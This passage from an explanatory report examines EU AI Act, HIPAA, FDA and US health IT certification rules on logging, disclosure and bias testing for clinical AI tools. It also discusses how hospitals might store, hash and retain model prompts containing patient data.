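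Emergency triage systems are high-risk by a different route, because the Act names them in Annex III, its list of sensitive uses. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set different start dates for the two routes. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, just before the original deadline of 2 August.

| System | Start of the logging duties |
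|---|---|
| Emergency patient triage, listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical device that needs an outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| System already on the market by its start date, with no significant design change | None, unless intended for public authorities |
| Older system intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A triage system can also be a medical device. The Omnibus specifies which assessment procedure applies to a system in both categories, but it doesn't specify which start date applies, so the developer would be safer preparing for the earlier one.

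The exemption for older systems could last for years. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a system before the start date, it can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Replacing the language model inside a prescribing assistant might well count as a significant change, but the Omnibus does not address that case.

The European Commission could also narrow these duties before they take effect. By 2 August 2027, it must specify where existing product laws already give equal protection, and it can limit the AI Act's requirements in those areas. This power covers Articles 12 and 19 but not the hospital's duty under Article 26, which would have little effect if the system no longer had to produce logs.

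A separate proposal would go further by moving medical devices to the part of the Act where the high-risk requirements do not apply directly, according to Osborne Clarke. The logging duty for treatment software would then disappear unless lawmakers wrote similar rules into device law. Triage systems would still be high-risk under Annex III.

### American audit logs

In the United States, the most relevant logging duty comes from the Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Its audit-controls standard, section 164.312(b), requires hospitals to use mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems containing electronic health information. A log showing that Dr. A opened patient 0417's chart at 10:14 helps to meet this standard, but an investigator could not use it to find out what text the software sent to the model.

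Section 164.316 requires hospitals to keep their security policies for six years, along with written records of any action, activity or assessment that the Security Rule requires them to document. It does not name raw audit logs, though people sometimes take it to include them. The more natural reading is that a hospital must keep its logging policy and any required records of its log reviews for six years, but not every log entry. A cautious hospital might still keep the logs that long, because a requirement to "record" activity could be read as a requirement to document it.

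State medical record laws may require longer retention if the model's output becomes part of the chart. The US health department proposed a stricter Security Rule in January 2025, and a final version could change these duties.

### What must American decision-support tools disclose?

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is final guidance on which tools fall outside the legal definition of a medical device. A tool must meet four criteria to be excluded, and the fourth is that a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendation. The guidance is not binding, but the criteria come from a statute.

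Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the version issued on 29 January, lists FDA's recommendations for the fourth criterion. The software or its labeling should identify the intended patients and required inputs, describe how the developer built and validated the tool, and list its sources, with the date or version of any clinical guideline. The output should alert the clinician to missing or unexpected patient data.

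FDA's recommendations would have helped the doctor in the pneumonia case. The shortened guideline excerpt conflicts with FDA's advice that a tool's recommendations should rest on inputs that do not omit material information. But a tool could display everything on FDA's list to the doctor without saving any of it. In this guidance, FDA also doesn't ask developers to show that a displayed source influenced the answer.

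FDA lists software that gives treatment options for adults with pneumonia symptoms as an example of a tool that can fall outside device regulation. The status of software that names a single antibiotic is less certain. FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. NICE lists more than one alternative for the woman with a penicillin allergy, so a tool that offered only doxycycline might not qualify.

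A tool intended for time-critical decisions does not meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its suggestions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA moved this limit from the third criterion to the fourth but still did not define which decisions are time-critical.

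Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that federal certification rules for health software require developers to provide detailed information about any predictive tools, including AI, that they supply as part of certified software. This "model card" includes how the developer trained and validated the tool. It can help a hospital decide whether to buy the tool, but it contains nothing about individual calls.

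ASTP/ONC, the federal office that runs the certification program, has proposed a rule called HTI-5 that would remove the model-card requirements entirely, according to its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. The rule was still a proposal in late August 2026, so the requirements still applied.

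HTI-5 would also remove the certification criterion on audit reports, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Hospitals would still have to meet HIPAA's audit-controls standard, but they could no longer rely on certification to ensure their software can produce such reports.

### Is counterfactual testing compulsory?

None of these rules requires counterfactual probes. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to test them, manage their risks and examine their data for possible bias. Developers could use invariance and responsiveness tests as part of that work.

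The Omnibus's new Article 4a makes bias testing easier to justify legally by letting developers and hospitals process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health data, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It expressly creates no obligation for hospitals, or for developers of systems that are not high-risk, to look for bias.

Testers may use real sensitive data only if synthetic or anonymised data would not work. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. A hospital that wanted to change the ethnicity in real notes and send them to an outside company's model would need legal advice on whether that counts as sharing. Invented cases, like those Young and Matthews used, avoid this problem.

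### A prompt is itself a health record

The pneumonia prompt contains the woman's diagnosis, allergy and insurance status. A cancer prompt may contain a whole chart. Software that queries the model ten times about one patient may save ten copies of the patient's data, and each extra copy is another place it could leak from.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires organizations to limit personal data to what they need for a stated purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that they were still under negotiation. In the United States, HIPAA's "minimum necessary" standard limits many uses of patient data outside treatment, including quality reviews.

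This conflict is harder to resolve because Article 12 is vague. It doesn't clearly require full prompts to be kept, so a hospital can't cite it when a patient asks why her notes were kept twice, and needs its own justification. The strongest one is that nobody can investigate a harmful suggestion without the exact input, but this supports keeping prompts only for as long as such an investigation is realistic.

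Storing the full prompts separately from the main log reduces the risk. The main log can hold the time, model version, event identifier and a hash of the prompt, while the full text is kept in an encrypted store that few people can open. A pharmacist who questions one suggestion would get access only to that patient's prompt, and the system would record who opened it and why. Technical staff could check that logging works without reading patients' notes.

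If the chart wrongly listed a penicillin allergy, the patient can ask the hospital to correct it, but the log must still show the error because that is what the model received. The hospital can attach a dated correction to the log entry instead of overwriting it.

When the retention period ends, the hospital can delete the text of the prompt and keep the hash to verify any copy produced later. The text cannot be recovered from the hash, so the hospital can then replay the suggestion only if an exact copy of the prompt survives elsewhere.

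A hash does not always hide the information behind it. If software hashes a date of birth alone, someone can hash each of the roughly 36,500 dates in a century and look for a match. Using a secret key in the calculation prevents this, provided the hospital stores the key away from the log. The hospital then needs the key to verify a copy.

Replay also creates a privacy problem, because the 100 runs in the earlier review would send the woman's notes to the model 100 times, possibly on another company's servers. Under HIPAA, the hospital would generally need a contract requiring that company to protect the data. Replacing her name and other identifying details first would reduce the exposure, but it would also change the input. The reviewer could check whether this affects the output by running the original and pseudonymised prompts on a model inside the hospital, although the result might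 not hold for the outside model.

The hospital still has to choose a retention period. It could keep every prompt for a fixed time, and keep disputed cases and a small random sample for longer. The fixed time could depend on how long the harms it most wants to investigate usually take to appear. A shorter period better protects patients' privacy, but if a harm is discovered after the prompt has been deleted, investigators can't replay it. The AI Act's six-month minimum is a poor guide because it is the same for a tool that suggests a five-day course of antibiotics and one that helps plan years of cancer treatment.
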